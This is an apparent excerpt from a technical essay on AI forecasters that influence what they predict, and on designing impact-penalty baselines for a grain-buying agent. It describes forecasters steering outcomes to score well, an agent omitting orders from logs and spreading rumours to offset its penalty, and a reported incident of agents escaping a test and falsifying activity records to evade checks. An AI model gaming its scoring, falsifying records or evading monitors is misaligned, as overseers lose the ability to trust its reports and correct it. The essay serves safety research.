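*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes removing the reward for predictability by scoring the forecaster on an unbiased estimate of the distance between its forecast and the probabilities that the forecast brings about. For a yes-or-no event, that distance can be (p − q)², which is the expected squared error without the variance term, q(1 − q), that rewards predictability. Multiplying the errors from two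 independent outcomes of the same forecast gives an unbiased estimate of (p − q)². Under this score, the 75% coin forecast has an expected penalty of 0.0056, and the self-consistent forecast of 64.3% has none.

This requires two independent outcomes under one forecast, but a grain market produces only one price a month. It also gives every self-consistent forecast the same perfect score, so if the agent always buys, the forecast of 10% still gets that score.

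### Incentives that training leaves hidden

A forecaster can have an incentive to steer without learning to act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the score, and revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden. For example, any classifier would score better on its final test if it memorised the answers, but developers keep the test out of its training data, so the incentive stays hidden.

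Krueger and colleagues built two small tests to see which training methods reveal a learner's incentive to change its own future data. In the prediction test, the learner guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess is zero for both. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against its own previous move. If the agent cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step.

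| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

The designers told the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it was supposed to defect every time.

Learners trained with ordinary gradient methods almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed. Each learner's own training still took no account of future scores, but the selection step kept learners whose earlier moves had improved their later scores.

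Cooperation also arose without outer selection. A Q-learning agent that put no weight on future reward cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Cooperating looked better to the agent than it was because the agent usually repeated its last move. It therefore mostly cooperated just after cooperating, when the reward was 0, and mostly defected just after defecting, when the reward was −½.

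A company could reveal the incentive by accident in the same way. Refitting a forecaster on the biased coin leads to a forecast of 64.3%. If the company instead ran many versions and kept whichever had the smallest error when used, the forecast would drift towards 75%, even though no single version had learned to steer the outcome.

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited the next. This brought unwanted behaviour close to its ordinary level in both tests, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with ten learners and selection at every step. Rotation did not work well in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training made predictions more accurate, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users more than ordinary training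 did. Among learners of equal accuracy, population-based training caused extra change only when accuracy was above 60%.

Rotation would probably not help with published grain forecasts either. In both tests, the benefit of influence comes one step later, when another learner has taken over. A grain forecast moves the price in the same month, so the forecaster that issued it gets the benefit.

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a forum post, proposes giving the prisoner's dilemma to language models. A prompt could tell the model what its goal is, but the model might then fail because of the wording, or because it is only imitating a character who plans ahead. The post instead recommends fine-tuning the model on immediate reward and seeing whether it cooperates, though a capable model might recognise the published test. Nobody appears to have reported results.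 The nearest evidence is in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024), which studied deployed language models in general rather than the accuracy of forecasters. It found that these models can pursue an objective through their effects on the world and cause harmful side effects.

Training on historical records does not guarantee that a forecaster will ignore its influence, because nothing in the records responds to its forecasts. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, notes that a model may learn from such records to seek a good score, and keep seeking one where its forecasts do have effects. A model that searches possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score would steer outcomes as soon as it could predict how its forecasts affect them.

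### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

One way to remove the incentive is to score a forecast only against outcomes it can't affect. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody will read the answer. A mechanism occasionally erases an answer before anyone sees it, and the oracle is scored only on those answers. It doesn't know which answers will be erased, so it has to make every answer a good forecast of a world in which nobody reads it.

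The oracle can therefore issue useful warnings that prevent what they predict. If doctors respond to a forecast of readmission by arranging follow-up care and the patient recovers, an ordinary accuracy score penalises the forecaster. The counterfactual oracle is not penalised, because its score depends only on cases in which the doctors never saw the warning.

In the grain market, suppose that traders who see no forecast act as though the forecast were 3%. The price rises 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5% if the agent stays out and 6.5% if it buys. An oracle scored on unread forecasts from months when the agent buys will learn to forecast 6.5%, because erasing the forecast removes its effect on the price but not the effect of the purchase. To get a do-nothing forecast, the company has to score the oracle only in months when nobody reads the forecast and the agent stays out.

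If one forecast in twenty is erased, 100 months yield only about five scores, and in each of those five months the company goes without a forecast and an order of grain. The resulting forecast also describes a market where no forecast is published. If the company publishes a forecast of 3.5% and the agent stays out, the price rises 3.75%. The gap is small because traders in this example respond weakly to forecasts, but it could be large in a market with a tipping point.

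*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which the erasures happen only in the oracle's planning model, so real users can read every answer. However, the planning model then has to predict what people would do without the answer, which is another baseline that nobody observes.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can transmit only a limited amount of information. This limit leaves less room for manipulative messages, but very short messages can still steer a market. In the grain market with three self-consistent forecasts, an oracle allowed to say only "4%" or "10%" could bring about either price rise.

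### Blocking optimisation through the forecast's effects

Another approach lets people read the forecast but prevents training from using the effects. A stop-gradient is an instruction that makes training software treat a quantity as fixed when it works out how to adjust the model. If the quantity is the outcome's probability R(p), the rate at which the score improves becomes

g′(p)(R(p) − p).

The part that rewarded influence is gone. The remaining part is zero only when the forecast is self-consistent, as long as G is curved there. On the biased coin, training moves the forecast towards 64.3% instead of 75%.

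Treutlein and Hudson show that ordinary training on observed outcomes has, on average, the same effect as repeated refitting. They prove that if the response slope is below 1 at a self-consistent forecast, training in small enough steps converges to that forecast from any nearby starting point.

This forecaster does not favour any self-consistent forecast over the others, so the one it reaches depends on its starting point. In the market where 4%, 6% and 10% would all come true, a forecaster that starts at 5% moves down to 4%, and one that starts at 7% moves up to 10%. The forecaster does not deliberately steer towards 10%, but it may still end up there. Treutlein and Hudson consider such a forecaster safer than one that chooses among outcomes, but they think the safest forecasters would predict only things they cannot influence.

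The protection also depends on the training method. Policy-gradient methods try different forecasts and reinforce those that score well. They measure the score after people have responded, which brings back the missing term. Learning a Q-value for each possible forecast also brings it back, as does searching over training settings and keeping those with the best total score. Such a search is how the incentive returned in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

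Even a perfectly implemented stop-gradient does not produce a do-nothing forecast. If the agent buys every month, the forecast settles at 10%, as it did when the company refitted it on last month's price.

### Making forecasters compete

A designer could ask for separate forecasts of what will happen under each possible decision. If the forecasts affect the outcome only through the decision, they have no further influence once the decision is fixed. But the forecaster can still influence which decision people make.

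Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit where a certain kind of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the forecaster reports both figures accurately, the hospital gives the extra care and the expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it reports a 95% chance of death with extra care, the hospital withholds the care. The expected squared error is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, because an outcome with a 90% chance is easier to predict than one with a 20% chance. The false figure doesn't add to the forecaster's error, since no patient receives the extra care.

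Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. If there is only one forecaster and the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, a decision-maker who always picks the option with the best forecast cannot be sure of picking the best option. Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and give each its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others.

Suppose forecaster A tells the lie and forecaster B is honest. For each option, the hospital uses the more favourable forecast, so it uses B's forecast for extra care and provides that care. A's expected squared error is (0.95 − 0.2)² + 0.16, and B's is 0.16. Each forecaster's score is its rival's error minus its own, so the 0.16 cancels, and A scores −0.56 and B scores +0.56. Unpredictability in the outcome adds equally to both errors, so neither forecaster gains from making the outcome more certain. If both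 lied, either could gain by telling the truth.

Hudson proves that when every forecaster knows the true probabilities, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster could do better by changing its report while the others keep theirs. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the option they would prefer if they knew the truth. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those with this zero-sum form can achieve such a result, so developers are unlikely to get it by accident.

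Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. Hudson deliberately rewarded the forecasting model during training for influencing the decision. Without competition, the model became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, but its accuracy across all actions rose and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. In some runs, the competitors were two slightly different versions of one model. This arrangement also undid manipulation a model had already learned, faster than removing the reward for influence did.

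An impact penalty is most vulnerable to bad forecasts about the options the agent doesn't take, because those forecasts are never scored. If the agent can buy grain or do nothing, and it buys, nobody checks the do-nothing forecast. Hudson's main theorem guarantees that forecasters benefit from honesty about the chosen option, but for the other options it guarantees only that honesty doesn't hurt them. A very inaccurate forecast is still risky, because a rival could get the decision-maker to choose that option and then gain from the error, but a moderate error could last. Hudson shows that choosing at random among the acceptable options restores the incentive to be honest about each of them. The grain agent would therefore have to do nothing some of the time, chosen at random.

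Traders who read the forecast create a further difficulty, because their orders can change the price. Boeken and colleagues prove that, when the designer knows only which variables affect which, a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist only if the condition blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome. Conditioning on whether the agent bought grain does not block the path through the traders. The designer could keep the forecasts from them, or ask for the price given both the agent's decision and the traders' orders. But those orders partly depend on the agent, so the second option leaves out the agent's impact through them, which the penalty should count.

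### Training that takes no account of consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of a stop-gradient to all of training. The proposed system, Scientist AI, has a predictor that estimates a statement's probability given a fixed set of data. The data separate verified facts from records that somebody made a claim, so that the predictor learns to explain what people say without imitating them.

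They require training to be consequence-invariant. Informally, no part of training may reward, rank or select a predictor because of what happens, or would happen, when people use its answers. The rule also applies to choosing among saved versions of the model, so it forbids the selection that caused failures in Krueger and colleagues' tests. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. Observations made after deployment may be included in a later dataset as ordinary evidence, but they cannot influence the training run that produced the current predictor.

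The formal definition uses relabellings of possible worlds. A relabelling σ qualifies if it leaves the past unchanged and preserves the probability that every event had before the data came in. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ, where Q(y | x) is the probability it gives to y when x is true. For training, the requirement is that relabelling the predictors before and after an update leaves the probability of that update unchanged. Training that favoured one of two equally probable futures would violate this, because swapping their labels would change which predictor it favoured.

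Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step. The probability of going up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore self-consistent, so a forecaster could drive the number to 10 with forecasts that were all correct, by announcing 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above 10.

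In this example, swapping up and down is a valid relabelling. A consequence-invariant predictor that announces 75% at 5 must therefore announce 25% at −5, so it cannot push the number towards 10 from both 5 and −5. But it can push the number towards 0 from both, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. It matters for a price forecast because holding a price near its middle value can make it more predictable. The informal rule still forbids training from rewarding such behaviour, but the symmetry would not rule it out in a predictor that had acquired it by chance.

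Bengio and colleagues' main theorem says that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up, before training, of any group of predictors with similar training error. The second is the most that training can multiply such a share. The proof is short if the second number is assumed to be finite, but the argument for safety requires both numbers to be small. Bengio and colleagues think they are, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training would favour those errors. They concede that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

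That reasoning doesn't protect an impact penalty very well. It concerns harms that need many errors or very large ones, and it doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data. One moderate mistake in a single do-nothing forecast can make a penalty fail. If the agent bought in every record, the honest forecast would be very uncertain, because the data fit a do-nothing figure of 4 as well as one of 8 or 10. The penalty would then need a rule for handling that uncertainty.

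The proposal makes the choice among self-consistent forecasts explicit. The predictor estimates what would follow from publishing each possible forecast, and separate code looks for one that would come true if published. If there are several, the code must choose by written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. In the grain market, where forecasts of 4%, 6% and 10% are all self-consistent, somebody would have to write down why 4% is preferable. If no forecast is self-consistent, the code can choose the one with the smallest gap between the forecast and the predicted outcome.

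### An honest forecaster beside a separate planner

Suppose one of these methods works, and the forecaster privately and correctly predicts that the price would rise 4% if the agent did nothing. The purchasing agent is a separate planner that earns its task reward minus the squared gap between the actual price and that forecast. It can still offset its purchase's effect on the price by spreading the rumour that frightens other buyers away. This cuts the penalty to 0, even though the forecaster has gained nothing and deceived nobody.

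Asking the forecaster about the whole plan doesn't help if the penalty depends only on the price, because the honest forecast for buying and also spreading the rumour is still 4%.

The company could also undo the separation by selecting the two models together. Suppose a typical order is worth 12, traders read the forecasts, and the company tries several pairs of forecaster and planner. If a pair publishes 4% and buys, it earns 12 − 9 = 3 a month. A pair whose forecaster happens to publish 10% earns the full 12. If the company keeps the pair that earns more, it selects the steering forecast, even if it trained each forecaster only for accuracy.

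Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover agents built around the predictor, but they suggest using the predictor as a guardrail. It would estimate how much a proposed action raises the risk of harm and block the action if the increase is too large. The designer has to specify the harmful event in advance, so the guardrail could stop the rumour only if the designer had included the shortages that a false rumour could cause.

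## Taking the baseline out of the agent's hands

Training can make a forecaster more honest, but a designer can also take the do-nothing forecast away from the agent. The food company could fix the forecast in advance, have someone else make it, or measure the do-nothing price by switching the agent off.

### Freezing the forecast

Suppose the company writes down a do-nothing forecast of 4% before starting the agent and never changes it. The agent no longer benefits from rewriting the world model or announcing 10%, and the baseline can't drift. A standing order that raises the price by 7% incurs the full penalty of 9.

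The market still changes for other reasons. If a bad harvest lifts the do-nothing price rise from 4% to 6%, an idle agent incurs a penalty of (6 − 4)² = 4, which it can cut to 0 by pushing the price down 2 points. If a good harvest lowers the do-nothing rise to 1%, idling incurs a penalty of 9 and buying incurs none, so the penalty encourages the agent to buy. Krakovna and colleagues found the same fault in the starting-state baseline, which made their agent take the sushi off the belt.

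Carbon markets have had this problem. Verra, which certifies carbon credits, awards them to forest projects that keep deforestation below a baseline. It says that deforestation in Brazil rose under President Bolsonaro and that nobody could have predicted this when the baselines were set. Verra has since shortened the time between baseline reassessments from ten years to six for most projects.

Reassessing the baseline accounts for outside changes, but it can also include the agent's own effects in the baseline. Suppose the agent buys every month and the company resets the forecast once a year to the latest month's price rise. The monthly penalty is 9 in the first year and 2.25 in the second, and it continues to fall by three-quarters each year. The total over all time is 144, compared with 12 under monthly refitting. A frozen forecast would give a penalty of 108 every year.

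The company could instead freeze a formula that predicts the price from rainfall and stock levels. A bad harvest would then raise the forecast without any refitting. But stock levels depend partly on what the agent has bought, and the formula would still reflect how traders behaved before the agent arrived.

### Giving the forecast to someone else

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, propose using the Scientist AI predictor to check a separate agent's important actions, such as installing a software patch, before they happen. Other software would use the predictor's estimates to decide whether to allow the action, request more checks or refer the decision to a person.

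If an outside firm forecast grain prices this way, the agent could not rewrite the firm's model or choose which forecast to publish, but it could still affect the baseline through its earlier actions. For example, if it had left a standing order with a broker, the firm would honestly answer 7% when asked "what if the agent stopped now?" Traders would also respond to the firm's published forecasts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that when several different forecasts would each come true if made, even a purely predictive AI could in effect choose freely among them.

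The agent might also alter the firm's data. Suppose the firm knows how much each order moves the price, but learns about the orders from the agent's log. If the agent leaves two-thirds of the orders out of the log, the firm attributes 1 point of the price rise to the agent instead of 3, and its do-nothing forecast is 8%. Once the firm publishes that forecast, buying raises the price by 9% and the penalty is 1.

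Some agents have already found ways to falsify such records. Lu and Bengio describe an incident that OpenAI reported in July 2026, in which agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. The agents developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. They were trying to get past a check of their records that did not exist. Lu and Bengio suggest copying an agent's actions to a separate monitor through a one-way channel. The monitor never queries the agent or writes to storage the agent can reach, so the agent has a harder time detecting the monitoring and changing its behaviour in response.

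Even with sound data, a firm that had seen only months when the agent bought could make the same error as the agent and forecast 10%.

Outside forecasts can also require a lot of computation. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, agents processed about 6.3 times as many tokens (pieces of text) on digital office tasks, and 3.2 times as many on household tasks, when a world model could block their actions. The forecasts were less reliable for later steps, which is a problem for a penalty on effects that take a month to appear. Agents sometimes remained safer even when the researchers deliberately corrupted the forecasts, so safer behaviour is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

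### Fixing the default by contract

In May 2026 Chen proposed insuring AI agents one action at a time. Before each action with outside effects, the agent pays a charge equal to

risk of loss if it acts − risk of loss if it takes the default.

The contract specifies the default action in advance, so that nobody can pick a convenient one after seeing the penalty. The default is the least committing action that serves the same intent, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email, or simulating a trade instead of making it. If the agent's action has less impact than the default, the penalty is zero.

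An agent that takes the default therefore incurs no penalty, however the harvest turns out. It also gets no credit for reducing risk, so it has no reason to buy grain and then push the price back down.

Chen's scheme also deals with an agent that splits a large action into small ones. The contract defines a unit, such as one company over a set period, and keeps a running total E of the agent's exposure within it. An action that adds ΔE receives a penalty of Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E), where Φ gives the penalty for any total. The penalties for successive actions add up to the penalty for the final total, however the agent divides its actions. If Φ squares the total effect on the grain price, 30 memos that each add 0.1 points receive a combined penalty of 9, whereas the penalties came to only 0.3 when each memo's effect was squared separately.

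An operator could still spread its actions over several units. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) gives an example in which the charge for each session is half of any refunds above $100, so ten sessions that refund $100 each would incur no charge. Chen proposes adding up everything under common control and charging $500, half of the total. This works only if the insurer can see that the sessions belong together, and a manager whom the agent has persuaded to order grain would probably not count as under common control. Chen adds that a contract that can't be gamed can still permit safety failures.

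Even with a fixed default, the charge depends on a prediction of what would follow from it. Chen allows that prediction to come from a simulator, a causal world model or estimates based on past records, all of which can be wrong. The choice of default can also make the charge ineffective. Suppose the grain agent's default is to draft an order for a manager to approve. If the manager approves every draft, the price rises 7% whether the agent drafts the order or places it directly, so the charge is zero.

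### Switching the agent off at random

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a noisy switch with only a tiny chance of keeping their AI off, which was enough because the AI only had to model that case. A company could raise the chance to one in ten and treat the switch as a real experiment. Because the switch would pick the idle months at random, they should otherwise resemble the months when the agent buys.

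Suppose the published forecast has already drifted to 10%. The price rises 10% in months when the agent buys and 7% in months when the switch blocks it. The trial correctly measures the 3 points that buying adds. But without the purchases or the drifted forecast, the price would rise only 4%, so the full effect is 6 points. The trial misses the 3 points that come from the forecast because traders read it in both kinds of month.

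| Published forecast | Price rise if the agent buys | Price rise if the switch blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 |

The company can find the missing points only if it varies the forecast too. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studied this problem for forecasts about individuals, such as a lender's estimate of whether a borrower will default. If a fixed rule turns a borrower's details into a forecast, no amount of data can in general separate the forecast's effect from the effect of those details. Adding randomness to the forecasts solves this for any forecast in the range the randomness covers.

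The company does not need to publish a forecast as low as 4%. If it published 9% and 11% at random in blocked months, the price would rise 6.5% and 7.5%. Each extra point of forecast therefore adds 0.5 points to the price rise, and extending that line downward gives the honest forecast of 4%. This method works only if the price responds to the forecast in a straight line. In the market with the tipping point, the price rises 10% after any forecast above 8%, so the company would conclude from the same trial that the forecast has no effect and that the do-nothing figure is 10%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend using such estimates only for gradual changes, because estimates for larger changes depend more heavily on assumptions.

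Trials are also slow. If other factors make the price rise vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the company needs about 16 idle months to estimate the 3-point effect to within roughly 1 point. At one idle month in ten, the company would forgo 16 orders over more than 13 years, and the market may change in that time.

Delayed effects can distort the comparison in either direction. If the agent makes up for a blocked order by buying twice as much the next month, the price rises 13% that month, and comparing the two months gives an effect of 6 points. Traders who have come to rely on the agent won't change their habits in one month, so the trial measures the effect of a pause, not of the agent's permanent absence. A broker with a standing order from the agent would keep buying during a blocked month and hide the effect completely. The switch therefore has to cancel the agent's earlier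 arrangements, and the agent must not be able to predict when the switch will operate.

People may behave differently if they know a trial is under way. Managers might order grain themselves, and traders might wait for the agent to return. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested sealing their AI in a box so that people could not see whether it was active. A market trial would be harder to conceal because traders can see when a large order is missing.

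#### A test from electricity markets

Some electricity programmes pay customers to use less power when supplies are short. They measure the reduction from a baseline, the amount the customer would otherwise have used, and some customers have inflated their baselines to earn more. *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues, 2017) describes a scheme that lets customers report their own baselines but chooses at random whom to call on. Customers who are called earn a reward for every unit they use below their reported baseline, while the others pay a penalty for every unit below theirs.

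Suppose power costs 10 cents a unit and the reward is 30 cents. A customer who overstates the baseline by one unit gains 30 cents if called. If not called, the customer loses at least 10 cents by paying the penalty or buying power they don't need. The customer therefore does best by reporting honestly if the chance of being called is at most one in four. *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* (Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues, 2019) found that a scheme of this kind did better than the baseline estimates in common use.

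The grain agent could report its own do-nothing forecast on similar terms. Suppose nobody else sees the report, the switch blocks one month in ten, and the price rises 7% when the agent buys and 4% when it doesn't. The company penalises the gap between the price and the report every month, but gives blocked months more weight. If the penalty is the unsquared gap, the agent does best by reporting 4% once a blocked month counts more than nine times as much as an unblocked one. If the penalty is the squared gap, the agent's best report is 6.7% with equal weights and 5.5% with a ninefold weight, and no finite weight makes it exactly 4%.

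### The same month without the agent

Trials give an average over many months, but a designer may want a baseline for one particular month. Suppose the agent buys in a month when a strike adds 2 points to the price rise, and the price rises 9%. With the same strike but no agent, it would have risen 6%. Measured from 6%, the penalty is 9 instead of 25. Krakovna and her co-authors wanted this kind of comparison in 2020, with chance events held the same, but it was unclear how to make one outside a simulator.

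In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) built counterfactual world models for this purpose. Each model takes what actually happened and predicts what would have happened if the agent had acted differently and all the chance events had stayed the same. With a simulator, they can train the model on pairs of runs that have the same random events. Without one, they train an ordinary diffusion model, which generates the next image from random noise. They run it backwards to find the noise that would have produced the observed image, then run it forwards from that noise with a different action.

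Kim and colleagues used these predictions to train agents, crediting an action for doing better than the alternatives would have done under the same chance events. In a browser game where a dinosaur must avoid obstacles, agents trained this way hit 3.8% of obstacles, averaged over fifteen training runs. Agents trained with an ordinary world model, which generates new obstacles each time, hit 7.9%, though their results varied widely between runs.

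The method assumes that the random events don't depend on the agent's policy. This is true in the game, where obstacles appear regardless of how the dinosaur moves, but not in a market where traders adapt to the agent. Kim and colleagues also prove that their training method is unbiased with any causal model that fits the observed probabilities and gives exact counterfactuals. An impact penalty needs the right causal model, because models that fit the same probabilities can give different baselines.

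Suppose that without the agent the price would rise by either 2% or 6%, with equal probability, and that with the agent it rises by either 5% or 9%. Buying may add 3 points every month, or it may turn the 2% months into 9% months and the 6% months into 5% months. Both explanations fit the records perfectly. After a rise of 9%, the do-nothing figure is 6% under the first explanation and 2% under the second, so the penalty, which is the squared difference, is either 9 or 49. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that no amount of ordinary data can settle such questions without further assumptions. Random idle months don't settle them either, because the agent can't both buy and stay idle in the same month.

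The paper offers a solution for physical systems in which the action and the disturbance are separate forces, such as a boat's engine and a hidden current. Its estimate for the grain market would be

do-nothing outcome = observed outcome + (forecast if idle − forecast if buying).

In the month of the strike, this gives 9 + (4 − 7) = 6, the correct value. In four simulated physical systems, the method explained 86–96% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, compared with 38–46% for the same world models used in the ordinary way. The guarantee is for short time steps, and the method fails when the disturbance changes the size of the action's effect. For example, grain purchases might well move the price more during a shortage. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) shows that the average squared error in such cases equals the variance of the action's effect. If buying adds 1 point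 in half of all months and 5 points in the rest, this error is 4.

This method would add no new information to an impact penalty. The penalty subtracts the estimated do-nothing outcome from the observed outcome, so the observed outcome cancels and leaves 7 − 4, the difference between the two forecasts. The strike no longer affects the penalty, but errors in the forecasts still do. If the model predicts that buying adds only 1 point, the estimated do-nothing price is 8% and the penalty is 1. If traders have read a published forecast of 10%, the baseline also still includes the effect of that forecast.

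More elaborate models can infer the month's hidden circumstances instead of relying on this formula. But *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that unless that inference is well calibrated, the result is "only conditional generation with causal language attached". The model also needs evidence about inaction, and Yang and colleagues point out that a policy which always takes the same action in a given situation provides no evidence about the alternatives. A counterfactual world model could therefore adjust a baseline for one month's luck, but the company would still need idle months to learn the average effect of buying.

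### Which remedies block which routes

The table is based on two assumptions. If the company uses random idle months, it calculates the baseline from the trial. The penalty compares the actual price with the baseline, except under the contract, which has its own charge.

| Route | Frozen forecast | Outside model | Contractual default | Random idle months | Counterfactual world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
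| Changing the agent's beliefs | Blocked | Blocked | Open | Blocked | Open |
| Altering the data | Blocked | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Choosing a forecast that moves the price | Blocked | Blocked | Open | Blocked only if forecasts vary too | Open |
| Learning only from months when the agent bought | Blocked | Open | Open | Partly blocked; fully if forecasts vary too | Open |
| Leaving a standing order | Blocked | Open | Blocked if the prediction includes it | Blocked only if the switch cancels it | Open |
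| Offsetting a purchase | Open | Open | Blocked | Open | Open |
| Steadying the price while idle | Open | Open | Blocked | Open | Blocked if luck and purchases act separately |
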